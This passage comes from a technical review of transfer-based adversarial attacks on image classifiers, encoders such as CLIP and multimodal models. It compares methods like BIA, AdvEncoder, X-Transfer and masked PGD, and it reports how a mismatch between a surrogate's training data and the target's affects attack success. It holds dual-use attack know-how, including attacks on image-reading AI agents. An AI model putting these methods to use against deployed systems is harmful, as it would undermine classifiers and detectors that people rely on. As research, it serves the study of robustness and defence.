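| CIFAR-100 | 74.3% | 54.3% | 35.0% | 39.0% |
| STL-10 | 77.6% | 74.6% | 69.0% | 69.8% |
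| SVHN | 96.0% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 86.1% |

On ImageNet, the two generators did almost equally well. On the fine-grained targets, accuracy after the attack was about twice as high with the class loss as with the feature loss, as one would expect if the class loss overfits to ImageNet's classes. The coarse-grained results are less clear. With this surrogate, the class loss did slightly better on three of the four datasets, but with VGG-16, the feature loss did better on all four and reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 57.4%, compared with 66.4% for the class loss.

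Both generators had little effect on SVHN, whose house numbers look least like ImageNet photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that low resolution widens the gap for the CIFAR datasets. Another possible reason is that developers usually build fine-grained classifiers from networks already trained on ImageNet. If these targets were built that way, they had more in common with the surrogate than their datasets suggest.

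Two additions to BIA narrow the gap further. Random normalisation changes the brightness and contrast of the training images, because datasets differ in both. For example, pixel values vary about twice as much in ImageNet as in SVHN. Random normalisation lowered accuracy on the coarse-grained targets by a further 3 points, averaged over four surrogates. The other addition averages all the feature maps at the chosen layer and uses the result to concentrate the attack on the main object. It lowered average accuracy on the fine-grained targets from 46.5% to 36.4%.

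The best layer to attack depends on how much the target's data differs from ImageNet. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an early layer worked best against coarse-grained targets, a middle layer against fine-grained ones and a late layer against other ImageNet models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that early features are more alike across datasets, while later ones are more specific to the surrogate's training data.

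Breadth of data also seems to help. When Zhang and colleagues trained BIA's generator on about 5,800 bird pictures with a bird classifier as the surrogate, the CIFAR-10 target kept 82.6% accuracy under attack, compared with 57% to 72% when they used ImageNet and ImageNet surrogates. They recommend a large source dataset for this reason, but the experiment changed both the surrogate and the generator's training images, so it doesn't separate their effects. Adding more surrogates trained on the same data helped less on CIFAR-10. Using four ImageNet models instead of one lowered the target's accuracy only from 57.4% to 55.0%, though it lowered a bird classifier's from 53.0% to 29.2%.

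Later generators have improved on these results. *NAT* (2025), which targets individual neurons, lowered average accuracy on the same three fine-grained datasets from 90.8% to 40.9%, compared with 50.9% for BIA and 70.7% for Naseer and colleagues' generator. When the attacker could make ten attempts per image, NAT lowered accuracy to 18.0%.

### Encoders without classes

Many public models are encoders, which have no classes and turn an image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Some are trained by self-supervised learning, and others learn from captions. The best known of those trained on captions is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training), which has an image encoder and a text encoder. CLIP is trained to give an image and its caption similar embeddings, and mismatched pairs different ones. It classifies an image by comparing the image's embedding with those of the class names,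 so it can handle new classes without further training.

A feature attack works on an encoder without modification because the attacker only has to change the embedding or an earlier layer's output. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) trains a BIA-style generator against two self-supervised encoders, DINO and MAE. Wang and colleagues say DINO contributes global structure and MAE contributes local detail. Using both encoders was the most reliable choice across coarse- and fine-grained targets, though DINO alone did better against one car classifier.

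How well an encoder works as a surrogate depends greatly on whether the target contains the same one.

### When the target contains the same encoder

Many developers download a public encoder and fine-tune it (train it further) on their own smaller dataset. An attacker who guesses which encoder they used has most of the weights the target started from, without seeing any of its data.

In the simplest case, the developer leaves the encoder g unchanged and trains only a final linear layer with weights W. The attack then changes the target's class scores by

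W · (g(x′) − g(x))

The attacker can compute the part in brackets exactly and lacks only W. A large change in the embedding is likely to change the answer for many different choices of W. If the target's encoder was trained independently, the attacker knows neither W nor the part in brackets. *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) gives an early version of this explanation, suggesting that each of the fine-tuned model's scores may be a weighted sum of the original model's scores.

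When developers fine-tune the whole encoder, g changes too, but not evenly. Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, compared encoders before and after fine-tuning and found that the later layers changed most and the first layers least. They therefore computed a single perturbation δ, to be added to every image, that makes the first layer's output as large as possible:

maximise the average of ‖f₁(x + δ)‖²

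They also included random noise images of varying brightness and contrast, so that δ would not depend too much on the pre-training images. Attacking a middle layer worked best on ImageNet, but attacking the lowest layers worked best on the fine-tuned models.

Ban and Dong fine-tuned each encoder for ten tasks, including recognising cars, pets and food. The average success rates at a budget of about 13/255 were as follows.

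| Public encoder | Best earlier method | First-layer attack with noise images |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, SimCLRv2 | 59.34% | 72.20% |
| ResNet-50, SimCLRv2 | 69.28% | 77.80% |
| Vision transformer, MAE | 77.69% | 95.30% |

These rates count every error on the test set, including those the target made before the attack. The rates varied widely between tasks, from 11.40% to 94.99% for ResNet-101.

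The first layer isn't always the best to attack. *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024) attacks the first layer of MAE but the eighth layer of DINO. It also reports that the original and fine-tuned encoders' features were more similar on adversarial examples than on clean images, which suggests that the encoder's weaknesses remain after fine-tuning.

Ban and Dong computed their perturbations with images from ImageNet, the dataset the encoders had been trained on. In *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023) assumed an attacker who has the encoder but knows neither its pre-training data nor the target's. Their method, AdvEncoder, trains a generator to produce one perturbation for all images. The loss pushes the altured images' embeddings away from the originals'. It also rewards changes to fine texture, because a large change in the embedding may still leave an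 image within its class.

They attacked classifiers built on 14 encoders, with a budget of 10/255. Averaging their results for the encoders pre-trained on ImageNet gives these success rates:

| Target's task | Attacker used CIFAR-10 images | Attacker used ImageNet images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 84.8% |
| STL-10 | 56.7% | 64.3% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 71.9% | 78.3% |
| ImageNet | 73.6% | 78.8% |

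Having the encoder's own pre-training images improved the attack by 5 to 8 points, so an attacker who has the encoder's weights loses fairly little by not having those images. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned all the weights of one encoder and report that the attack remained strong.

They found that Ban and Dong's method depended more on the pre-training images. With CIFAR-10 images and classifiers trained on STL-10, its best version averaged about 42% over six encoders, against 56% for AdvEncoder. The encoders were smaller than those in Ban and Dong's own tests and the budget was lower, so this isn't a direct check of the earlier results. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) describes such attacks as a significant risk to building on public encoders.

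### When the target's encoder is independent

Success usually drops when the target's encoder is different from the surrogate's. In a small comparison in *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents that read images, an attack succeeded 82% of the time on one CLIP encoder, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. The figures are rounded and preliminary, and the encoders differ in architecture and training method as well as data.

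The results for AdvCLIP, an earlier attack on CLIP, are harder to interpret. In *Sample-agnostic Adversarial Perturbation for Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (2024), AdvCLIP lowered accuracy on one task that used the same encoder from 77.0% to 5.5%, and on two others from 77.9% to 49.7% and from 64.0% to 28.0%. *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) tested it on nine CLIP encoders, where it removed only about 3% of the accuracy on average. But the nine included the two types of encoder used to compute the perturbations, and the two papers used different tasks, so a change of encoder can't fully explain the low average.

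Huang and colleagues' own method, X-Transfer, did far better. It computes one perturbation for all images by reducing the similarity between the embeddings of clean and altered images. Each step uses a few encoders from a pool of public CLIP encoders that excludes the targets, favouring those that the current perturbation fools least. The next table gives the share of the targets' accuracy that each attack removed, averaged over nine CLIP encoders. X-Transfer used a perturbation budget of 12/255.

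| Surrogates | Average of eight datasets | CIFAR-10 | Cars | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several image classifiers (Meta-UAP) | 50.8% | 79.3% | 28.5% | 30.9% |
| One CLIP encoder | 48.4% | 72.7% | 26.3% | 31.2% |
| Pool of 16 CLIP encoders | 69.2% | 86.6% | 52.1% | 56.0% |
| Pool of 64 CLIP encoders | 75.6% | 87.6% | 64.6% | 63.4% |

A single CLIP encoder did no better than a group of ordinary image classifiers, even though the targets were also CLIP encoders. So training on a huge set of web images isn't enough to make a single model a good surrogate. Using a pool of 16 encoders added about 21 points. Most of that gain came from the pool rather than the selection method, since picking encoders at random still gave 66.9%.

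The surrogates' training data may account for part of the pool's advantage. The encoders that X-Transfer chose most often were trained on several different web collections, and Huang and colleagues infer that this variety matters. But the pool also mixes architectures and sizes, and they did not vary the pre-training data alone. They did vary the images used to compute the perturbation, which made no important difference. The surrogates' training data also affected how the perturbations looked, with encoders trained on satellite pictures producing perturbations that resembled satellite pictures.

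Work on defences also provides evidence that pre-training data matter. *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) transfers AdvEncoder's attacks between encoders pre-trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The hardened targets resisted more easily when the surrogate had been pre-trained on a different dataset from theirs. Zhou and colleagues had already found that AdvEncoder could transfer between the two datasets, so a mismatch seems to weaken the attack without stopping it.

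Encoder surrogates also work against models with a different purpose, such as writing text about images. Huang and colleagues applied their perturbation to four of these models, and with the pool of 64 it lowered caption scores on one standard dataset by 29% to 64%. The four models have their own image encoders, none of which was in the pool. Attacks of this kind are now common. For example, *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) uses three CLIP encoders against 15 such models.

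There is less evidence about ordinary classifiers with no link to CLIP. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (2026) attacks a ResNet-18 that detects AI-generated pictures, using a surrogate built on CLIP's features. The attack worked in only one direction. In the other, it fooled the detector on none of the 122 correctly classified pictures, even though the attacker had used 9,000 queries to fit the surrogate.

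## How much does a mismatch in training data reduce transfer?

A surrogate's training data can differ from the target's in its samples, its classes or its image domain. Suppose that the target recognises 50 breeds of dog in photographs:

| Mismatch | What the surrogate might train on |
|---|---|
| Samples | Other photographs of the same 50 breeds, from the same source |
| Classes | Photographs of 50 breeds, only some of which the target recognises |
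| Image domain | Drawings of the same 50 breeds |

Most experiments introduce several mismatches at once. For example, Naseer and colleagues attacked ImageNet models with a surrogate trained on chest X-rays, so the surrogate's and targets' training data shared no samples, classes or kinds of image. To measure how much one mismatch reduces transfer, an experiment has to change only that mismatch and keep the architecture, training set size and attack the same.

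### Other samples from the same source

Szegedy and colleagues ran the first such test on MNIST, training models on separate halves of the data. Enlarged perturbations succeeded 98% of the time when the surrogate and target were trained on the same half, and 43% of the time when they were trained on different halves. Before the perturbations were enlarged, when each was just big enough to fool the surrogate, the rates were 6% to 26% for the same half and 5% to 8% for different halves. The measured drop in transfer from using different samples therefore depends heavily on the size of the perturbation.

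In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) repeated the test with modern networks and three public medical datasets. They divided each dataset's patients into two groups with about the same number of images and trained the target on one group. They trained surrogates on the same group, the other group, or half of the other group. All networks started from random weights, and the attacker never queried the target. The perturbation budget was small, equivalent to about 2.5/255.

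The measure of success is the fall in the target's AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a lower value means the attack has made the classifier score healthy images above diseased ones more often than not. The table gives the target's AUC, averaged over two attacks (FGSM and PGD) and two architectures.

| Surrogate's architecture | Surrogate's training data | Eye scans | Chest X-rays | Tissue samples |
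|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Same as target's | Target's own | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Same as target's | Other patients | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Same as target's | Half of the other patients | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Different | Target's own | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| Different | Other patients | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Different | Half of the other patients | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.71 |

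When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but was trained on different patients, the attack lost about 30% of its effect on eye scans and X-rays and 57% on tissue samples. This mismatch is so mild that it would still be complete overlap in the taxonomy of Suya and colleagues. Halving the surrogate's training set as well weakened the attack a lot on eye scans, a little on X-rays and not at all on tissue samples.

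Using a surrogate with a different architecture from the target's reduced transfer about as much as training it on different patients for eye scans, and more for the other two datasets. When the architectures already differed, also changing the patients made little difference except on eye scans.

Two medical classifiers with no patients in common can still share more than a million training images if both were pre-trained on ImageNet, and this can undo much of the protection that private data gives. In another test, Bortsova and colleagues trained the target on only a tenth of its group's data and the surrogate on all of the other group's. When both networks started from ImageNet weights and had the same architecture, the attack lowered the eye-scan target's AUC from 0.88 to 0.13. When both started from random weights, it lowered the AUC only from 0.61 to 0.60, although that target was barely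 useful even before the attack. On the other datasets, the pre-trained targets' AUC fell much less, by 0.11 and 0.06.

### Varying classes and samples separately

An attacker may not know the target's classes either. *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (Richards, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a hospital system that grades pain from patients' facial expressions. A patient seeking drugs could collect pictures of faces and train a surrogate, but medicine has many ways to classify pain, and the patient wouldn't know which one the hospital uses. The attacker in this study can't query the target and has only one attempt.

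Richards and colleagues trained each model on half of a dataset's classes, so a CIFAR-100 model learned 50. They used only half of the original training images for each model, which let them change the overlap without changing the size of the training sets. The surrogate and target shared anywhere from two classes to all of them, and 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the training images within those shared classes. The researchers trained a new surrogate and a new target for every combination, and ran each combination five times with different random selections.

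The surrogate and target always had the same architecture. The attack was PGD with ε = 0.3 and up to 1,000 steps. Success was measured by the drop in the target's accuracy on test images from the shared classes.

The next table gives the correlation between success and each kind of overlap. A correlation of 1 means success rises in a straight line as overlap increases, −1 means it falls in a straight line, and 0 means there is no straight-line relationship.

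| Dataset | Classes in full dataset | Architecture | Correlation with shared classes | Correlation with shared data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | ResNet-18 | 0.82 | 0.32 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | ResNet-50 | 0.66 | −0.43 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Wide ResNet-50 | −0.31 | 0.81 |
| Mini-ImageNet | 100 | ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.82 |

Less overlap in training data sometimes helped the attacker. On CIFAR-10, attacks did better when the surrogate and target shared no training images than when they shared all of them, and on CIFAR-100, attacks did better with fewer shared classes. Richards and colleagues have no explanation for these reversals, but they say the variation between runs is too small to account for the one on CIFAR-100.

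Class overlap mattered more for the two datasets with ten classes, and data overlap mattered more for the two with 100. One reason may be the number of training images per class, which is 5,000 in CIFAR-10 and 500 in CIFAR-100, so two separate samples of a CIFAR-10 class may teach a network nearly the same thing. However, the researchers used different architectures for different datasets and trained for 10 to 200 epochs, so this comparison isn't controlled.

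Suya and colleagues cite the study as evidence that attacks can succeed much less often without high overlap. The results support this for data overlap on CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet and for class overlap on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, but not as a general rule.

### Why the numbers are hard to interpret

Results varied more from run to run when the models shared fewer classes. In a finer-grained test on a sample of ImageNet, the variation was high whenever the models shared 25 classes or fewer. An attacker with one attempt therefore can't rely on the average result and has to plan for a worse one.

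Some of this variation probably comes from how the study measures success. Only images from shared classes count, so two shared classes in CIFAR-100 leave just 200 test images. If those classes are maple and oak trees, the result may be very different from a run with clocks and sharks.

The perturbation budget is also very large. Papernot and colleagues used the same ε of 0.3 on handwritten digits, which stay readable, but three of these four datasets are colour photographs. Zhang and colleagues' drawn circles fooled ImageNet models 98% of the time at a third of this budget, without any surrogate. Some of the damage at ε = 0.3 may therefore not depend on what the surrogate learned, and the study has no comparison with random noise of the same size.

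PGD also seems to have been a weak transfer attack here. With half the classes and three quarters of the data shared, it lowered accuracy on Mini-ImageNet by 35 percentage points, more than in any neighbouring combination but not much for such a budget. PGD may have overfitted to the surrogate because it takes many steps. Richards and colleagues added momentum, which usually reduces such overfitting, but it gave only small gains in some combinations. A stronger transfer attack might depend differently on overlap.

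A correlation also doesn't show the size of an effect. If success rises in equal steps across the five levels of data overlap, the correlation is exactly 1 whether success goes from 30 to 32 points or from 10 to 90, but only in the second case does an attacker have much reason to care about overlap. The AUC figures from Bortsova and colleagues, by contrast, show directly how much the attack loses.

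The evidence for full ImageNet is even more limited. Richards and colleagues tested only 2, 50 and 100 shared classes and ran each combination once. They estimated that running the full set of combinations five times would take 11,100 GPU hours.

### Masking random classes

Ordinary PGD changes an image in whichever way most easily causes an error on the surrogate. If the surrogate has classes for both beagles and basset hounds, the attack may make a beagle look slightly more like a basset hound. This is little use against a target that has no class for basset hounds.

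Richards and colleagues' masked PGD attack prevents this by hiding random classes from the attack. Each iteration has three steps:

1. Draw a random mask that multiplies some of the surrogate's class scores by 0.
2. Take a PGD step using the masked scores.
3. Repeat with other masks, 100 in total, and average the resulting perturbations.

A score multiplied by 0 stays at 0 however the image changes, so it has no gradient for the attack to follow. When the mask hides "basset hound", the attack must make the surrogate wrong in another way. The average favours changes that work against many different sets of classes, and such changes are more likely to work against the target's unknown set.

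On CIFAR-100 and Mini-ImageNet, masking almost eliminated the effect of the number of shared classes. Attack success then rose steadily with the proportion of training data in common, as expected. The single runs on ImageNet showed the same general trend with more variation.

This makes the attack easier to plan. Richards and colleagues suggest that an attacker or defender run masked PGD on two models with few shared classes and no shared data, and treat the result as a lower bound on success. The bound isn't guaranteed, because the two models have the same architecture and their training data comes from the same dataset, while a real target may differ in both respects.

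Masking also takes a lot of computation. With 250 iterations and 100 masks, each image needs 25,000 gradient calculations, compared with 1,000 for the longest ordinary attack in the study.

### Adversarial training under mismatch

Using Mini-ImageNet, Richards and colleagues trained both the surrogate and the target on adversarial examples, a method meant to make classifiers more robust. These targets lost less accuracy to the attack than ordinary targets did, but they started with lower accuracy and ended up as much as 5.9 percentage points less accurate under attack. This gap was smallest when the surrogate and target shared all their classes and data, and it tended to grow as they shared fewer classes. The amount of shared data made almost no difference to the gap.

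Richards and colleagues suggest that adversarial training overfits to the defender's own data and classes. But they adversarially trained the surrogate too, which may also have helped the attacker, since a mildly robust surrogate can produce examples that transfer better. The design of *Defense That Attacks* can separate these effects because it pairs ordinary and adversarially trained surrogates with both kinds of target. However, it varies architecture and model size across its eight surrogates and 16 targets, not training data.

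*Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (Serrano, Umlil and Thomas, 2026) also found that adversarial training can fail on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained five deepfake detectors on FaceForensics++, a collection of real and faked faces. They attacked the detectors with a budget of 9/255, using test images from either that collection or another one, Celeb-DF. The table shows how often each attack succeeded against detectors with and without adversarial training on that attack. The attacker always computed the adversarial examples on an ordinary detector with the target's architecture.

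| Attack | FaceForensics++, ordinary | FaceForensics++, hardened | Celeb-DF, ordinary | Celeb-DF, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 20.2% | 65.1% | 58.4% |
| FGSM | 71.7% | 31.5% | 48.4% | 66.1% |

Adversarial training worked well on images from the training collection. On Celeb-DF, it barely helped against PGD and made FGSM more successful.

The surrogate and target both trained on FaceForensics++ in every case, and only the images under attack changed, so the fall from 99.6% to 65.1% doesn't measure the effect of a mismatch between their training data. The success rates also include images that the detector got wrong before the attack, and the ordinary detectors were already much worse on Celeb-DF, with an AUC of 0.80 compared with 0.95.

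### Surrogate data and commercial services

The owners of commercial services keep their training data secret, so an outsider can't measure how much it overlaps with a surrogate's. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) varied the surrogate's training and tested whether this affected transfer to services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They trained some surrogates to recognise objects, using about 500 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, and others to classify the gender of people in 10,000 photographs.

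They prepared three versions of each training set: one with the original images, one with augmented images (rotations, colour changes and so on), and one with adversarial examples added. They also trained each surrogate with and without ImageNet pre-training. The table gives their estimates of how much each choice changed the services' error rates, in percentage points. The last row compares two attacks for scale. Google's service doesn't classify gender, so the last two columns cover the other three services.

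| Change | Objects | Female faces | Male faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmented instead of original images | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.0 |
| Adversarial examples in the training set | +1.0 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| ImageNet pre-training | −1.8 | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| FGSM instead of PGD | +7.0 | +3.6 | +2.3 |

None of the three changes to the surrogate's training moved the error rate by much more than 2 points, and two of them helped on one task and hurt on the other. The pre-trained object surrogates were about 5% more accurate than the others but slightly worse for untargeted attacks. Mao and colleagues conclude that training a good surrogate takes trial and error.

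We can learn little about overlap from this experiment, however, because every version of a training set came from the same pictures. A surrogate trained on rotated copies of 5,000 photographs learns nothing about objects that those photographs don't show. The pre-training comparison tests overlap more directly, since it adds the rest of ImageNet. But in the object task, Mao and colleagues trained only the last layer of the pre-trained networks, so they changed more than the data.

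The attacks may also have been too crude to reveal small differences between surrogates. Mao and colleagues drew random patterns that changed every pixel value by 0.1 (25.5/255), stopping when one fooled the surrogate or after 1,000 attempts. These patterns caused errors on 16.5% to 39.1% of images, depending on the service. Their gradient-based attacks averaged only 6.4% to 23.2%.

### Different sources and different domains

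Two people who collect pictures of the same classes usually get them from different places. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) imitated this in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* by building each training set twice, once from Google's image search and once from Bing's. The tasks were distinguishing cats from dogs, bicycles from motorbikes, and men from women. They trained 72 models, with three architectures and four levels of class balance, and tested every possible pair of models within each task.

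In experiments by Alecci and colleagues, attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, whichever search engine the training pictures came from. The researchers also conclude that the choice of source affects transfer, but their evidence for this is weak. Their statistical test compares attacks from Bing-trained surrogates on Google-trained targets with attacks in the opposite direction. The sources are mismatched in both cases, so the test can show that direction matters but not how much the mismatch reduces transfer. The two sources may also have overlapped, because the researchers removed duplicates within each collection but don't mention removing pictures that appeared in both.

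Their results on class balance are clearer. When a target had trained on four times as many women as men, attacks easily made it misclassify men, whatever the balance of the surrogate's training data. Making it misclassify women was much harder. This difference is mainly due to a weakness in the target, which an attacker can exploit without matching the target's training data.

There is less controlled evidence about image domains. When Huang and colleagues switched from ImageNet to COCO images, the average success rate of their attack on CLIP encoders fell only from 69.2% to 65.4%. But both collections contain ordinary photographs, and the surrogates stayed the same.

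Experiments with a true domain mismatch, such as ImageNet surrogates attacking house-number classifiers, usually change the classes too. Separating the two effects would require training surrogates of the same architecture on, for example, equal numbers of photographs and drawings of the same objects, then attacking the same target with each.

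## Why does a surrogate trained on other data transfer at all?

Training the surrogate on mismatched data usually weakens a transfer attack but doesn't stop it, because the surrogate only has to provide the right direction of change for enough of the pixel values.

### Two linear models

Suppose that a picture has only three pixel values. The target multiplies them by the weights (2, −1, 0.5) and adds up the results, and the attacker wants to raise this score. The attacker's surrogate has the weights (1, −1, −1). A sign attack on the surrogate raises the first value by ε and lowers the other two by ε, which changes the target's score by

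2ε + ε − 0.5ε = 2.5ε

An attacker who knew the target's weights would raise the third value as well and gain 3.5ε. The surrogate's third weight has the wrong sign, which reduces the gain by 1ε. Its first weight is only half as large as the target's, but this doesn't affect the gain because the attack uses only signs. If only the first weight had the wrong sign, the gain would have been reduced by 4ε, and the target's score would have fallen.

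Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, extended this reasoning to other classifiers by treating the loss as linear over short distances. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's. A perturbation of Euclidean size ε, computed on the surrogate, then raises the target's loss by about

ε · ‖g‖ · cos(ĝ, g)

The cosine between the surrogate's and target's gradients is 1 with white-box access, so it gives the share of the white-box effect that remains after transfer. Demontis and colleagues call this cosine gradient alignment. It is 0.63 for the two linear models. A per-pixel budget changes the measure slightly, making the share 2.5/3.5, or 0.71.

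The length ‖g‖ depends only on the target. If it is large, the target is vulnerable to any reasonably well-aligned surrogate.

Demontis and colleagues add a further factor, the variability of the surrogate's loss. To measure it, they train the surrogate several times on different samples from the same source and calculate how much the loss at a given point varies. High variability means the loss has peaks that depend on the particular training images, and an attack that climbs one of these peaks may have little effect on the target.

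They tested all three factors on the handwritten digits 8 and 9, using 5,900 images to train each target and 5,900 others to train each surrogate, without querying the targets. The models included linear classifiers, small neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees), each in a simpler and a more complex version. Attacks built on better-aligned surrogates came closer to the white-box attack's success. The simpler surrogates had less variable losses and transferred better on average. The simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to fool. Surrogates trained on only a fifth of the images worked about as well as those trained on all of them.

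A target's own weakness can make transfer easier, as it did with the random forests. Small perturbations crafted on most of the surrogates could fool them. In one tree, the choice between 8 and 9 depended on whether one pixel's value exceeded 0.002, and the attack had raised it from 0 to 0.028. Because the attack changed nearly every pixel, it was likely to cross a threshold like this on every path through a tree. Random forests were much more robust on a malware dataset, where the attack could change only a few features.

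### Predictive but fragile features

The formula doesn't explain why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar et al., 2019) attributes the alignment to the training data. A classifier learns any pattern that helps it predict the label, including patterns too faint for people to notice. Two classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same faint patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns can fool both.

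In their definition, a feature f turns an image x into a number. With two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if this average stays above zero after an attacker changes every image in the most harmful way the budget allows. Suppose a faint texture has an average of 0.2 and the attacker can lower that average by 0.5. The texture is useful but non-robust, because the attack brings its average down to −0.3 and it then points to the wrong class.

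Ilyas and colleagues tested whether such features are enough to train a classifier:

1. Take a training picture, such as a dog, and choose another class, such as "cat".
2. Change the picture slightly until an ordinary classifier labels it "cat".
3. Put it in a new training set with the label "cat". A person would still see a dog.
4. Train a new classifier on this set alone and test it on unaltered pictures with their correct labels.

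They chose the new class either at random or by a fixed rule, such as assigning every dog the class "cat". The table gives accuracy on the original test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Reduced version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class by fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

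The fixed rule gives the strongest evidence, although its accuracy is lowest. Under that rule, a network that had learned what dogs look like would have labeled real dogs "cats". The network scored 43.7%, where guessing gives 10%, so it must have learned from the faint perturbations. The random version gives slightly weaker evidence, because Gabriel Goh later found that a small part of its accuracy could come from robust features that the perturbations had altered.

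To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on the fixed-rule pictures, which they had altered using a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned most from these pictures were also, after ordinary training, fooled most often by the ResNet-50's adversarial examples. Five architectures are a small sample, but a separate experiment supports the same link. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that did not transfer, and they could not be used to train a good classifier. Some adversarial examples therefore don't involve useful features, but those seem to be of little use in a transfer attack.

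### What this predicts when the data differ

If transfer depends on shared features, it should weaken as the two training sets share fewer predictive patterns. A faint texture that separates cats from dogs in one collection may be absent from another, or may be associated with a different class. Nothing in the second collection would then train a target to respond to the texture as the surrogate does. Targeted attacks should weaken more than untargeted ones, because they succeed only if the texture changes the target's prediction to one particular class.

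Transfer should be possible even between quite different kinds of image. Photographs, paintings and X-rays all contain edges, textures and changes in contrast, and networks trained on any of them need to detect these. A perturbation that disrupts the surrogate's response to edges may also disrupt the target's, distorting the input to the target's later layers. This would help explain why attacks on a surrogate's first layers can work with very little training data, and why attacks on earlier layers did better when the target's data differed more from ImageNet.

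However, it is an inference that shared fragile features explain transfer across domains, because Ilyas et al. and Demontis et al. both used surrogates and targets trained on the same kind of data. Attacks could also succeed across domains simply because a strong enough pattern can fool many networks, even if it was made without a surrogate. Measuring gradient alignment between classifiers from different domains, such as photographs and X-rays, would help separate the two explanations.

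Research on reusing models provides some indirect support. Kaizhao Liang and colleagues found in 2021 that when a model's knowledge is useful for another task, its adversarial examples also tend to transfer, and vice versa. Networks trained to withstand large perturbations are an exception, since they are good starting points for new tasks but poor surrogates.

### Why a little robustness helps

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) started from the finding that adversarial training makes a surrogate better when the training perturbations are small and worse when they are large. They explain this with two properties of the surrogate.

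One factor is gradient similarity, the same cosine that Demontis and colleagues used. The other is smoothness, or how slowly the surrogate's gradient changes as the image changes. Zhang and colleagues measure smoothness with the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. If the Hessian's largest eigenvalue is σ, moving the image a short distance r can change the gradient by up to about σr, so a small σ means a smooth model. Agreement between the surrogate's and target's gradients at the original image helps little if the surrogate's gradient has changed direction after the attack's first few steps.

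Adversarial training makes the surrogate smoother but lowers its gradient similarity to the target. With small training perturbations, smoothness improves quickly and similarity falls only a little, so attacks transfer better. Larger perturbations add little smoothness because the surrogate is already smooth, while similarity keeps falling.

The next table separates the two effects. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 surrogates on CIFAR-10 in several ways, then used PGD to attack a VGG-16 trained on the same dataset. The input-gradient penalty discourages large gradients with respect to the pixels. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) favours weights that keep the loss low when changed slightly. The Jacobian penalty discourages raw class scores from changing quickly with the pixels.

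| Surrogate's training | Gradient similarity | Success at 4/255 | Success at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% |
| Input-gradient penalty | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% |
| SAM and Jacobian penalty | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% |

The input-gradient penalty left similarity almost unchanged but made the surrogate much smoother, and success rose by 22 points at the larger budget. SAM produced a less smooth surrogate with higher similarity, and it beat the penalty by 9 points at 4/255 but only 1 point at 8/255. This fits the theory, because smoothness should matter more when the attack moves the image further. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, however, the input-gradient penalty usually beat SAM, so neither property always matters more.

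Together, smoothness and similarity accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success rates, depending on the target and the budget. None of the training methods in the table requires information about the target, so an attacker with mismatched data could use them too. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the methods help as much with mismatched data.

The same pattern appeared on Alibaba's commercial classifier. At 8/255, attacks from ordinary surrogates succeeded 18.6% of the time, those from mildly robust surrogates 35.0% and those from strongly robust ones 15.6%. On Amazon's service, the rates were 9.4%, 9.6% and 7.8%, so mild robustness made almost no difference. Mao and colleagues had found no consistent benefit from adversarial training in their tests on commercial services. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the strength of the training matters, and that averaging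 over weak and strong versions could hide the effect.

More recent evidence comes from *Defense That Attacks*, which trained 36 architectures on ImageNet with perturbations of up to 2/255. The main comparison used small architectures as surrogates and larger ones as targets. The attack used momentum and averaged gradients over darker copies of the image, with a budget of 16/255. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on 2,000 attacked images, so lower is better for the attacker.

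| Surrogates | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
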